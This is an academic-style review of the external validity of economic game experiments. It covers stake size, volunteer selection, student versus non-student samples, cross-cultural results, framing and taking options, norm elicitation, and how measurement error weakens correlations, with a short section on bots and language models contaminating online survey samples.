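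Questionnaires let researchers ask about larger sums without paying them out. Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, asked 524 Czech biology students about amounts from roughly $1 to $10,000. The students offered smaller shares, and were willing to accept smaller shares, as the amount rose. In an earlier study by Straub and Murnighan, the lowest acceptable share stayed the same up to $100 and fell only when people imagined dividing $1,000 or $1 million. But Cameron's unpaid students were about as likely to reject a given share of an imaginary 200,000 rupiah as of an imaginary 5,000, while students playing for real money became more willing to accept as the stakes rose. Hypothetical answers about large sums are therefore a poor replacement for experiments that are too expensive to run.

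## Who takes part in the experiments

Most of the data from economic games come from students who answered a recruitment notice. Such a sample can misrepresent the wider population, because students may behave differently from other adults, and those who volunteer may behave differently from students who ignore the notice.

Write *V* for the average share given by student volunteers, *S* for the share that the whole student body would give, and *P* for the share that the whole population would give. The total error is

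$$V - P = (V - S) + (S - P).$$

Suppose the population would give 30 percent and students 24 percent, so that studying students creates an error of −6 points. If the more generous students volunteer and give 28 percent, self-selection adds an error of +4 points, and the total is only −2. An economist who compared these volunteers with the population would see a near match and miss both errors. A change in recruitment could then remove one error and leave the other. If the pay instead attracts more selfish students, who give 20 percent, both errors are negative and the total is −10 points.

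Selection is less of a problem for treatment effects, because a bias of the same size in both conditions cancels out, as with demand effects. It distorts the effect only if volunteers respond to the treatment differently from other people.

### Do generous students volunteer?

Levitt and List suspected that people who have social preferences, or who want the experimenter's approval, are the most likely to take part. They drew on psychologists' findings that volunteers often want to help science. But economists pay participants according to their choices, which could attract people who care mainly about money.

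To test whether volunteers behave differently from other people, a researcher needs to know how non-volunteers behave. Cleave, Nikiforakis and Slonim (2010), in *Is There Selection Bias in Laboratory Experiments?*, studied both groups by running the experiment in class. In May 2009, tutors in an introductory economics course at the University of Melbourne ran a short, unannounced experiment, and 98 percent of the 1,197 students present agreed to take part. Some played a trust game and others chose among lotteries. The tutors also handed out a flyer about future experiments. Of the students who had taken part, 74 percent expressed interest, 24 percent later registered in the participant database, and 12 percent came to a laboratory session in October.

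The students who came to the laboratory had been somewhat less generous in class. As first movers they had sent an average of $6.13 of their $20, compared with $8.13 for all the students (p = 0.02). Nearly 16 percent of students who had sent nothing came to the laboratory, compared with fewer than 9 percent of those who had sent $10 or $20. As second movers, those who came had returned 22.8 percent of what they received, compared with 25.9 percent for all the students, a difference that could be due to chance.

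The amount returned is the better measure of social preferences, because a first mover may keep her money out of caution. Only 67 of the laboratory participants gave complete answers as second movers, so the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with volunteers returning anywhere from about 8 points less than the average student to 1 point more. Volunteers may therefore be less prosocial than the average student, but they are unlikely to be much more prosocial, which is the bias Levitt and List had in mind.

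Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2011), in *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?*, used a much larger sample and a measure from outside the laboratory. Every semester, each student at the University of Zurich decides privately whether to give 5 francs to a fund for foreign students and whether to give 7 francs to one that makes loans to needy students. They matched these decisions with the laboratory's attendance records for 16,666 undergraduates, of whom about 11 percent had taken part in an experiment. At their first registration, before any of them had taken part, 75 percent of both the later participants and the other students gave to at least one fund.

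Averaged over all their semesters, participants gave 8.84 francs and non-participants 8.66. With so many students, the true gap is unlikely to exceed 0.4 francs, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap in dictator-game gifts could be larger, because donations and gifts had a correlation of only 0.29 among students who also played a version of the game. If people came to the laboratory because of the kind of generosity that the game measures, the gap in donations would be only about 0.29 times the gap in gifts, with both measured in standard deviations. A tenth of a standard deviation in donations could then correspond to a third of one in gifts, or about 9 percentage points, given the spread of gifts that de Quidt and colleagues found online. The Zurich records alone therefore cannot rule out a moderate bias. They are convincing mainly in combination with the Melbourne study, which measured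 behavior in a game directly and found no sign that generous people volunteer more.

### Money or a wish to help

Abeler and Nosenzo (2013), in *Self-selection into laboratory experiments*, tried to change who volunteers. They sent recruitment emails to 5,725 first-year students at the University of Nottingham, who had only just arrived. One version mentioned payment, another appealed for help with research, and a third did both. In their model, a student's utility from signing up is

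$$U = -c + \alpha(a+1)m + \beta(b+1)s.$$

Here *c* is the time and effort required, *m* is the payment she expects before reading the email, and *s* is the strength of her social preferences or need for approval. Mentioning money raises the expected payment by the fraction *a*, and the appeal strengthens the social motive by the fraction *b*. α and β are the weights of the two motives in her decision.

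| Email | Students contacted | Signed up |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and appeal | 1,722 | 13.8% |
| Payment only | 1,734 | 14.6% |
| Appeal only | 2,269 | 5.0% |

Leaving out any mention of money cut the sign-up rate by almost two thirds, so α must be positive. Leaving out the appeal made no detectable difference, which suggests that β is close to zero. But students may have learned nothing new from the appeal (*b* = 0), since they could already assume that researchers find experiments useful. A second test in that case is whether the few who sign up without any mention of money are unusually generous. They should be if social motives matter at all, because money did not attract them.

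The researchers invited the new recruits to the laboratory and found no significant differences among the three groups in a public-goods game or in choices about dividing money. The groups also scored about the same on Tsutsui and Zizzo's measure of eagerness to please the experimenter. But only 29 recruits from the appeal-only email came, so this second test could have missed a sizeable difference.

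Abeler and Nosenzo also point out a problem with interpreting the evidence from Melbourne and Zurich. If people volunteer out of generosity, volunteers should score higher on any good measure of generosity, so a finding of "no difference" would mean that the games measure it poorly. The email experiment tests separately whether generosity is why people volunteer, and most students seem to come for the money.

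The same holds for adults, at least in the one setting where nearly everyone took part. *Self-Selection and Variations in the Laboratory Measurement of Other-Regarding Preferences across Subject-Pools* (Anderson, Burks and colleagues, 2012) reports a sequential prisoner's dilemma run at a training school for truck drivers in the American Midwest. Trainees could join or spend the time in a break room, and 91 percent joined. The researchers compared these 1,069 trainees with 92 residents of Morris, Minnesota, who had responded to posters.

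Each player had $5. The first mover sent nothing or all of it, the second mover could send back any whole number of dollars, and the experimenter doubled whatever either of them sent. Everyone stated how much they would send back as second mover if they received nothing and if they received the full amount. The researchers sorted them into free riders, conditional cooperators and *unconditional cooperators*, who send money back even to someone who sent nothing. The mix of types was much the same among trainees and residents (p = 0.74). Even if every trainee who declined had been a free rider, the difference would not have been significant (p = 0.10). The trainees also scored no lower than the residents on a questionnaire that detects people who exaggerate their virtues, so the residents did not seem to have taken part out of a need for approval. The trainees came from a different population,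 younger and less educated than the residents, but adjusting for such differences did not change the result.

Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman reported in 2000 that students who had volunteered for a dictator game gave less than students who played it during class, the opposite of what Levitt and List feared. The professor's presence may have made the students in class more generous. The trucking study tried to avoid this demand effect by promising trainees that their new employer would never see their choices.

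### Students and other adults

The other half of the equation, the gap between students and everyone else, is larger and more consistent. Students are usually less generous.

Falk and colleagues recruited 295 Zurich students and 1,001 people from a representative sample of the city's residents to play the same trust game, with the same instructions and pay. Anderson and colleagues compared their Morris residents with 100 students from the local campus of the University of Minnesota.

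| Choice | Students | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich: francs sent, out of 20 | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| Zurich: francs returned after a transfer of 10 | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| Minnesota: first movers who sent their $5 | 55% | 74% |
| Minnesota: second movers who cooperated, conditionally or not | 63% | 79% |

(The francs returned come from the regression lines that the Zurich researchers fitted to all possible transfers.)

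Students in the Zurich experiment returned less than residents at every transfer, 15 percent less on average, but they raised their returns by nearly as much when the first mover sent more. For each extra franc sent, which the experimenter tripled, residents returned about 1.60 francs more and students about 1.54. A study using only students would therefore have correctly shown whether people repay kindness but underestimated how much Zurich's residents repay.

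In Minnesota, the difference between students and residents came almost entirely from unconditional cooperators, who were rare among students. Students were not significantly less likely than residents to be conditional cooperators rather than free riders. Residents received twice the students' fixed payment because they had to travel to the campus, and the larger payment could have made them slightly more generous.

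The gap in repayments disappeared once the Zurich researchers adjusted for age, marriage, education, politics and similar characteristics. In Minnesota it remained after such adjustments. The adjusted figures help to explain why students differ, but they are the wrong ones for judging external validity, because a city's residents differ from students in these characteristics.

Other comparisons mostly agree. Michèle Belot, Raymond Duch and Luis Miller had students and other Oxford residents play a set of classic games, and the students came closer to the selfish prediction in the dictator, trust and public-goods games. Ernst Fehr and John List found in 2004 that Costa Rican chief executives trusted more, and repaid trust more, than students did. In both groups, partners returned less when first movers threatened to fine them for returning too little. Partners returned more when first movers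 could have made the threat but chose not to.

A representative survey in the Spanish city of Granada is the main exception. Exadaktylos, Espín and Branas-Garza (2013), in *Experimental subjects are not different*, could separate the effect of being a student from that of being willing to volunteer, because their sample included both students and non-students, some willing to volunteer and some not. They concluded that students who volunteer are suitable subjects for studying social behavior. *Religious Pro-Sociality?*, for which interviewers visited 766 Spaniards instead of waiting for volunteers, agrees that volunteer students resemble the population on average but predicts more variety among ordinary people. If so, volunteer students would still be a poor guide to how many people are very selfish or very generous.

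### Correlations travel better than levels, with exceptions

Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, gave the same paid survey of many kinds of behavior to nearly all undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology, a representative sample of Americans, and workers on MTurk. The students' behavior differed in level from that of the other groups, but in a consistent direction, so it could serve as a bound on theirs. Falk and colleagues had likewise suggested using the student repayments they observed as a lower limit on the public's. In Snowberg and Yariv's data, correlations between behaviors were similar in all three samples. The students who came to laboratory experiments differed from their classmates in only a few respects.

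In an American Economic Association article, Snowberg gave the example of a discount rate, which measures how much less people value money they will receive later. The choice of sample matters to a researcher who needs the actual rate.

But correlations found in laboratory samples do not always hold in the wider population. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues compared Norwegian students with a representative sample of Norwegian adults in dictator and trust games. The students were more selfish and put different relative weights on equality, efficiency and reciprocity. Differences between male and female students also did not match those between men and women in the wider population. Volunteering alone can produce such a mismatch. In the Melbourne data, less risk-averse women and more risk-averse men were more likely to come to the laboratory, so the laboratory sample understated the difference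 between the sexes in attitudes to risk. Researchers who study differences between groups therefore cannot rely on the general finding that volunteers resemble other students.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran their games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, which differ from one another far more than Zurich's students and residents do. In the project's first report, published in 2001, average ultimatum offers ranged from 26 percent of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

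Responders varied just as much. The Machiguenga accepted nearly all of their low offers, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half. In those communities, accepting a large gift creates a debt to the giver, so a refusal may reflect this custom more than a view about fairness. In Lamalera, crews hunt whales together and divide the catch by detailed rules, and proposers there may have applied the same habit to the money.

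A society's average offer was related to its *market integration*, or how much people buy, sell and work for wages, and to how much a family's living depends on cooperating with people outside it. Together these accounted for about two thirds of the variation between groups in the 2001 analysis, while an individual's own wealth, age or sex explained little. These are correlations among a handful of societies, which the researchers ranked partly by judgment. A second round of experiments, published in 2010, used a firmer measure of market integration, the share of their calories that people buy instead of growing or hunting. Market integration again went with more equal offers, and so did belonging to a world religion.

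That same year Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that behavioral scientists draw conclusions about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, who are often outliers. Results from the games support this argument for levels of behavior, such as the size of offers. A researcher who had studied only students might have concluded that people everywhere usually offer about 40 percent in the ultimatum game.

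Simon Gächter replied that the suitability of students depends on the research question. Students understand instructions quickly, which is useful for testing a theory, and comparing students across countries keeps age and education roughly constant. He, Benedikt Herrmann and Christian Thöni had made such a comparison in 2008, using a public-goods game in 16 cities. When players could pay to punish each other, they mostly punished free riders in some cities, but in others they also punished those who had contributed most. Punishment consequently helped cooperation much less in some cities than in others, so a treatment effect found among students in one city did not always carry over to students in another.

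### Online panels and answers from AI tools

Online panels are a cheap way to reach non-students, but their members are not a cross-section of the public either. In Snowberg and Yariv's online appendix, 1 percent of MTurk workers were 65 or older, compared with 13 percent of the representative sample, and 32 percent had incomes below $20,000, compared with 17 percent. Answers from both the MTurk workers and the representative sample were also noisier than the students', which tends to weaken correlations.

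Since then it has become doubtful whether a person is answering. In a 2025 article by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of participants from an online panel said they had used a language model to help with open-ended survey questions. Also in 2025, Sean Westwood built a program that completes whole surveys by itself, with plausible mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents, but Westwood did not measure how often people use such programs. Neither study measured choices in economic games, where participants who only have to click on an amount have less reason to use a language model for help. However, a program that fills in surveys for the payment could click on an amount as easily as a person.

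How much a program posing as a participant distorts the results depends on how it plays. Suppose that human dictators give 28 percent of the money on average, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, and that a change in the game raises their gifts by 6 points. Some of the participants are actually programs that always give half. The experimenter also includes a second game, in which human choices have the same average and spread but are unrelated to the choices the same people make in the first.

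| Share of programs | Average gift | Measured treatment effect | Correlation between the two games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 6.0 points | 0 |
| 10% | 30.2% | 5.4 points | 0.06 |
| 30% | 34.6% | 4.2 points | 0.17 |

The programs make people look more generous and less responsive than they are. Because they give more than the average person in both games, they also create a spurious correlation between the games, which a researcher could mistake for a stable trait of generosity. Random noise would instead pull the correlation toward zero. A larger sample would contain the same proportion of programs, so it would make the estimates more precise without correcting them. If the share of programs grows from year to year, an unchanged population will appear to become more generous.

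## Wording, available choices and social norms

Changing a game's name, or adding an option that few people seem likely to want, can change how people play. Two versions of a game are *payoff-equivalent* if they offer the same options and payoffs and differ only in wording or story. A person who cares only about how much money each player ends up with should choose the same division in both.

### When the name of a game matters

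In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's decision. Suppose they earn $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $4 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting therefore pays a dollar more whatever the other player does.

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American college students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, called the "Community Game" for some students and the "Wall Street Game" for others. In the first round, about two thirds cooperated in the Community Game and about one third in the Wall Street Game. The students' acquaintances failed to predict who would cooperate and who would defect, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name. An experiment with Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions,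 had similar results.

In three large experiments published in 2013, Anna Dreber and colleagues found that changing the social framing of dictator games did not change dictators' behavior.

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, conclude that the difference arises because a game's name changes what players expect of each other. They too found more cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in one called the "Stock Market Game". But the name had no effect when only one player controlled her action, or when the players moved one after the other. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in those versions too.

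A game's name can change behavior just by changing what players expect of each other. Suppose a player feels guilty about defecting against a cooperator, and the guilt is as bad as losing $2. If she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* to her and defecting is worth (4 − 2)*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. She therefore cooperates when *p* is above one half. A friendly name that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 makes her cooperate, even though her preferences haven't changed.

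If the other player doesn't control his action, the name gives her no reason to revise *p*. If she moves second, she already knows what he did. A first mover still has to estimate how many people repay cooperation, but that number is the same under both names if the name doesn't change people's preferences.

A game's name probably matters when a player's best choice depends on what others will do and the name changes what she expects them to do. It should matter little to a dictator, who has nobody else's choice to predict.

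The rule does not predict which name will raise cooperation. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports higher contributions in a repeated game of sequential contributions when the experimenters called it the Wall Street Game. The difference disappeared after adjustment for players' beliefs about each other, which fits Ellingsen's explanation. But this adjustment is weaker evidence than Ellingsen's design, because people who contribute a lot may report optimistic beliefs to justify it. In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), Bernold and colleagues measured both preferences and beliefs in a series of public-goods games. Both predicted cooperation, but the framing itself had mixed effects.

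Wording can also affect how much dictators give if it changes whose money they think they are dividing. Bergh and Wichardt (2022), in *Mine or Ours*, compared three standard sets of dictator instructions in a classroom. The working-paper version, *Mine, Ours or Yours*, reports that recipients got 52 percent on average when the instructions suggested the task was about distributing money, and 35 percent when they suggested it was about generosity. Researchers often leave the instructions for such simple games out of their articles, so unreported differences in wording may explain some of the variation between published results.

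### Letting dictators take money

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) changed the available choices rather than the wording. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5. In the baseline game, dictators could give the recipient any part of the extra $5, in steps of 50 cents. In a second version, they could also take $1 from the recipient, and in a third, they could take up to $5. The fourth version had the same options as the third, but both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

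| Options | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

In List's experiment, the option to take a single dollar halved the share of dictators who gave anything. The baseline had only 24 dictators, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 59 percentage points. Nicholas Bardsley ran his experiment before List but published it later, in 2008. He found a similar pattern when dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

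Standard theories of inequality aversion cannot explain this result because they assume that people have a fixed ranking of the possible divisions of the money. A dictator who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing should still prefer it when she can also take $1. Adding that option should change her choice only if she likes it best.

Bardsley asked whether dictator giving is altruism or an artefact. If it is an artefact, dictators who can give from $0 to $5 give something because they infer that the experimenter wants them to use the range. When the range starts at −$5, they can choose an amount above the minimum and still take money. List prefers to explain the change in behaviour by social norms, though he calls this speculative. On his account, giving nothing seems mean when it is the most selfish option, but a dictator who could have taken money may think it decent enough to leave the recipient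 alone.

The version with earned money is evidence against the simplest form of the artefact reading. Dictators had the same options as in the third version, where the median dictator took $4.50. But when both players had worked for their money, 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took anything, and only 28 percent took money. If dictators had been responding only to the available options, they would have behaved alike in both versions.

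Both readings assume that dictators look for cues about what is proper. The readings differ on whether the rule dictators find is one they also follow outside the laboratory or one that exists only because of the experiment.

### Measuring a norm separately from behavior

The norm interpretation is hard to test if the only evidence for a norm is the behavior it is supposed to explain. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) therefore measured norms among people who did not play the game. The study described one of two dictator games to each of 199 participants. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the "bully" game, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both games allow the same eleven divisions of the $10.

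Participants rated each possible action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The researchers later picked an action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money therefore has a reason to report the rating she expects from others rather than her own. Participants can coordinate on the same answers only if they share some idea of what is appropriate.

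Krupka and Weber scored the four answers −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. The average score for an action *a* is its norm rating *N*(*a*), which enters the dictator's utility:

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a).$$

Here π(*a*) is the money she keeps, *V* is its value to her, and γ is how much she cares about behaving appropriately. The money and γ are the same in both games, so only differences in *N* can change her behavior. To estimate the weights, the researchers set *V*(π) = βπ and assumed that the probability of choosing an action is proportional to *e*^*u*(*a*).

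They estimated β at 0.656 and γ at 1.858, so one point on the rating scale is worth 1.858/0.656, or $2.83. The last two columns of this table add $2.83 times each of their ratings to the money the dictator keeps.

| Dictator keeps, recipient gets | Rating, standard | Rating, bully | Total value, standard | Total value, bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 | $7.73 | $7.45 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 | $7.19 | $6.65 |
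| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 | $6.75 | $6.10 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 | $6.55 | $5.92 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 | $6.40 | $5.75 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | $7.46 | $7.63 |

Raters consider it worse to take $3 from someone who has $5, as in the bully game, than to give only $2 to someone who has nothing, as in the standard game, although both leave the recipient with $2. In the model, the $8–$2 division is therefore worth 65 cents less to the dictator in the bully game. The equal split becomes slightly more attractive and overtakes keeping everything. The model predicts that dictators will choose an equal split 1.6 times as often as the $8–$2 division in the standard game and 2.7 times as often in the bully game.

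The ratings predict that more dictators will split the money equally in the bully game than in the standard game, and that fewer will leave the recipient with $1 to $4. To test this, the researchers had 106 other students play one of the two games as dictators, with their choices hidden from the experimenters. Leaving out the few who gave away more than half, 17 percent chose an equal split in the standard game and 37 percent in the bully game. The share who left the recipient with $1 to $4 fell from 46 to 28 percent. Recipients ended up with an average of $2.46 in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game, which allowed taking.

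The ratings also imply that dictators who do not split equally should be more likely to keep everything in the bully game than in the standard game. The evidence for this is weaker. Sixteen of 40 such dictators kept everything in the standard game and 16 of 31 in the bully game, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the difference is significant (p = 0.03) in an analysis that adjusts for class size and for the grouping of participants into sessions.

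### Applying the ratings to other experiments

The model fits these choices partly because the researchers estimated its weights from them. To test it further, they used the same weights, with new ratings, to predict dictators' choices in other researchers' experiments. In the experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, dictators could leave with $10 without the recipient learning about the game. Raters gave leaving a score of −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping $10 in the standard game. By the calculation above, leaving with $10 is worth $9.80 to the dictator, while staying and keeping $10 is worth $7.73. The model correctly predicts that many people who share when they have to play will leave if they can.

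The ratings also help explain the effect of List's taking option. Giving nothing was rated −0.75 when dictators could only give, but −0.26 when they could have taken $1. This supports the idea that the available options change the norm, although Krupka and Weber found that their weights predicted too much fair behavior in List's game.

Krupka and Weber describe people's concern for norms as fairly stable across the experiments. They estimate that moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one was worth $5.66 to their own dictators, $5.68 to those of Lazear and colleagues, and $2.67 to List's. List's dictators had $5 to divide instead of $10, so the amounts are similar as a share of the money, at 57 percent for Krupka and Weber's dictators and 53 percent for List's. If the weight on norms grows with the stakes, that could explain why dictators give a similar share of larger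 sums, but two levels of stakes are too few to establish such a pattern.

Raters might be guessing what most dictators do, or reporting what they would do themselves. Krupka and Weber reply that nearly all raters considered an equal split very appropriate, while most dictators chose something else. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings, so the ratings don't seem to be dictators' excuses for themselves. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to tipping and punctuality, for which norms are known to differ between countries. Krupka and Weber's 2013 article describes an early version of this work, in which foreign-born students gave different ratings when they had to match Americans' ratings than when they had to match those of people from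 their home country.

An average rating can hide disagreement. When rating the choice to give away all $10, 43 percent of raters chose "very appropriate" and 26 percent chose "very inappropriate". The average of 0.18 suggests mild approval, but few raters held that view. The method also measures a norm only for the situation the researcher describes, so a poor description of a workplace would produce a poor measure of its norms.

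### People who wait at red lights

Krupka and Weber estimated one average weight on norms for all the dictators in an experiment. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, measured how much each person cares about following rules, using a task that affects nobody else's earnings. The participant guides a stick figure past five red traffic lights. She starts with €8 and loses 8 cents per second. Each light turns green five seconds after the figure reaches it, but she can move it on sooner. The instructions read, "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green." Waiting at all five lights costs her €2.

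Of the participants who read the sentence stating the rule, 62.5 percent waited for at least the full 25 seconds. When the experimenters left it out for 48 others, only 12.5 percent did. Most of the waiting was therefore a response to the stated rule and not a habit from real traffic lights.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov then had some participants play ten rounds of a public-goods game in groups of four. Without telling the participants, they grouped those who had waited longer separately from those who had waited less. Both kinds of group began by contributing about 58 percent of their money. By the last round, the rule-followers were contributing 64 percent and the others 29 percent. The comparison is based on nine groups of each kind.

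When groups were random, contributions declined as usual, and waiting time did not predict how much a person contributed. If rule-followers were simply more generous, they should have given more in those groups too. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov think they were following a norm of conditional cooperation, which allows people to stop contributing when others do. The direct evidence for this is tentative, because rule-followers in random groups responded somewhat more to others' contributions, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

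Waiting time also predicted individual behavior only weakly in the other games. Among 67 dictators, its rank correlation with giving was 0.19 (p = 0.06). In the trust game, where the researchers had again sorted the groups, rule-followers returned more as second movers (p = 0.07) but sent no more as first movers.

One could object that people who wait at an imaginary traffic light are just obeying the experimenter. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept this description but regard responsiveness to an experimenter's wishes as one form of respect for norms. Their reply is a weak defense of external validity. If people wait and give because a researcher seems to want them to, the link between waiting and giving is little evidence of how they behave when no researcher is involved.

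Later work used simpler tasks and larger samples. *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) asked people to choose between two actions and told them that the rule was to take the costly one. Choices were similar in five countries. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 participants and explains conformity by four factors: respect for rules, incentives, social expectations, and concern for others. In the traffic-light task, waiting earns no reward and affects nobody else, but people may still wait because of what they think others do or approve of, so waiting time is not a pure measure of respect for rules.

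### Finding the same norm outside the laboratory

If people follow the norm that a situation evokes, a game predicts their behavior elsewhere only where the same norm applies. Krupka and Weber use this idea about norms to answer Levitt and List's concern that small changes in a game can have large effects on behavior. They point out that people tip at a coffee shop but not at a fast-food restaurant, and nobody concludes that tipping is an artefact. In their view, dictators who share in one version of a game but not in another are also following the norm that each situation evokes.

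To predict behavior outside the laboratory, a researcher would therefore have to use a game that matches the real situation's norm as well as its stakes and participants. In the ordinary dictator game, people consider an equal split the most appropriate action and strongly disapprove of keeping everything. That norm may suit two people dividing a windfall they received jointly, but it is a poor match for someone deciding whether to give her own money to a charity collector she passes.

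The rating method can be used to look for such mismatches. Krupka and Weber mention a study by Stephen Burks and Krupka that used it in a financial firm and found that advisers and their supervisors had different norms about how to treat clients. Job dissatisfaction tended to be higher where their perceptions of the norms did not match. The study shows that the method can be used in a workplace, but not that the ratings predict how advisers treat clients. The method's successful predictions of behavior in the 2013 article all come from variants of the dictator game. Krupka and Weber caution that norms may be harder to relate to behavior in trust and public-goods games, where reciprocity and uncertainty matter more.

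When a prediction of the norm account fails, one can also always say that the situation evoked a different norm. Researchers can prevent this by collecting the ratings before they observe the behavior. List's card dealers, who rewarded higher prices in an experiment but often not on the trading floor, would make a good test. They may think that selling a poor card for a high price is acceptable at a card show but not in an experiment, or they may think it equally wrong in both places but care less when nobody is watching. Researchers could pay dealers to match each other's ratings of such a sale in the two settings. If the ratings were the same, a difference in norms could not explain the difference in behavior.

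## Consistency across games and measurement error

If people follow whatever norm a situation evokes, someone who is generous in one game may be stingy in the next. Researchers who want to use a game as a personality test can check for this in the laboratory by having the same people play the game again or play a different one. If a person's choices hardly predict her later choices in the same game, they are unlikely to predict what she does at work. But a single choice is a noisy measure, so a weak correlation between choices can mean either that people have no stable trait or that the game measured the trait badly.

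### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose each measure is the sum of a stable trait and random error. The measure's *reliability*, *R*, is the share of its variation that comes from the trait. Error adds to the variation in each measure but not to what the two have in common, so the observed correlation is smaller than the true one:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

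The average observed correlation between game choices and behavior outside the laboratory is about 0.14. Correcting for measurement error means dividing this by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.5, the true correlation is 0.28. If the game's reliability is 0.5 but that of the outside behavior is only 0.25, as it might be for a single day's behavior, the true correlation is about 0.40.

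Measurement error also limits how well a game can predict behavior outside the lab. When errors are independent, the correlation between two plays of the same game equals the game's reliability. If that correlation is 0.5, the game can correlate at most 0.5 with real-world behavior that is measured equally noisily, and at most √0.5, or about 0.71, with behavior that is measured perfectly. A game can therefore correlate more strongly with real-world behavior than with a second play of itself only if the real-world measure is more reliable than the game. Correlations between different games are a weaker guide to how well either predicts real-world behavior, because the games may reflect different motives, each of which matters in some settings.

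The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If they have a correlation of *c*, the observed correlation becomes

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2} + c\sqrt{(1-R_1)(1-R_2)}.$$

Measurement errors in two games are likely to be correlated when people play both in one session, in the same mood and with the same idea of what the experimenter wants. If each game has a reliability of 0.5 and the errors correlate at 0.28, two unrelated traits produce an observed correlation of 0.14. The standard correction for measurement error, which assumes uncorrelated errors, would wrongly double this to 0.28.

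Even a correct adjustment for measurement error doesn't improve predictions. An employer who has seen one game choice from each applicant still has a measure that correlates 0.14 with the conduct she cares about. She could reach the adjusted correlation of 0.40 only with better measures.

### One model, four games

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested whether a person's dislike of inequality carries over from game to game. They used a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999. If player *i* earns *x*ᵢ and the other player earns *x*ⱼ, her utility is

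$$U_i = \begin{cases} x_i - \alpha_i (x_j - x_i) & \text{if she is behind or level,} \\ x_i - \beta_i (x_i - x_j) & \text{if she is ahead.} \end{cases}$$

The parameter α measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other player, and β measures how much she dislikes having more. Blanco and colleagues call α "envy" and β "guilt".

The participants were 72 students at Royal Holloway, near London, none of them economists. Each played four games once, in every role, and learned nothing about the others' choices until the end. The researchers used two of the games to estimate α and β. In an ultimatum game over £20, a responder who accepts £6 but rejects £5 is roughly indifferent between accepting and rejecting £5.50, which gives an α of 0.61. In a modified dictator game, each student chose repeatedly between keeping £20 while the recipient got nothing and an equal division that ranged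 from nothing each to £20 each. A dictator who switches to the equal division at £11 each is roughly indifferent at £10.50. She would give up about £9.50 to close a £20 gap, so her β is about 0.48. The researchers dropped 11 students who switched back and forth or had no clear lowest acceptable offer, which left 61.

The parameters imply what each person should do in other games. A proposer who raises an ultimatum offer by £1 closes the gap by £2, so anyone with β above 0.5 should offer half. In the two-player public-goods game, each £1 contributed returned 70 pence to each player. Contributing £1 therefore costs 30 pence and narrows the gap by £1, so it is worthwhile only if β exceeds 0.3. The same threshold applies to the second mover in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover can cooperate too, which gives each player £14, or defect, which gives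 her £17 and the first mover £7. The first mover's choice depends on α, because she risks ending up with the £7.

| Decision | People the model predicts | People who did it | Of those predicted to | Of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
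| Repay cooperation as second mover | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

(The first row leaves out two people who offered more than half. The third assumes that first movers know how much guilt second movers feel.)

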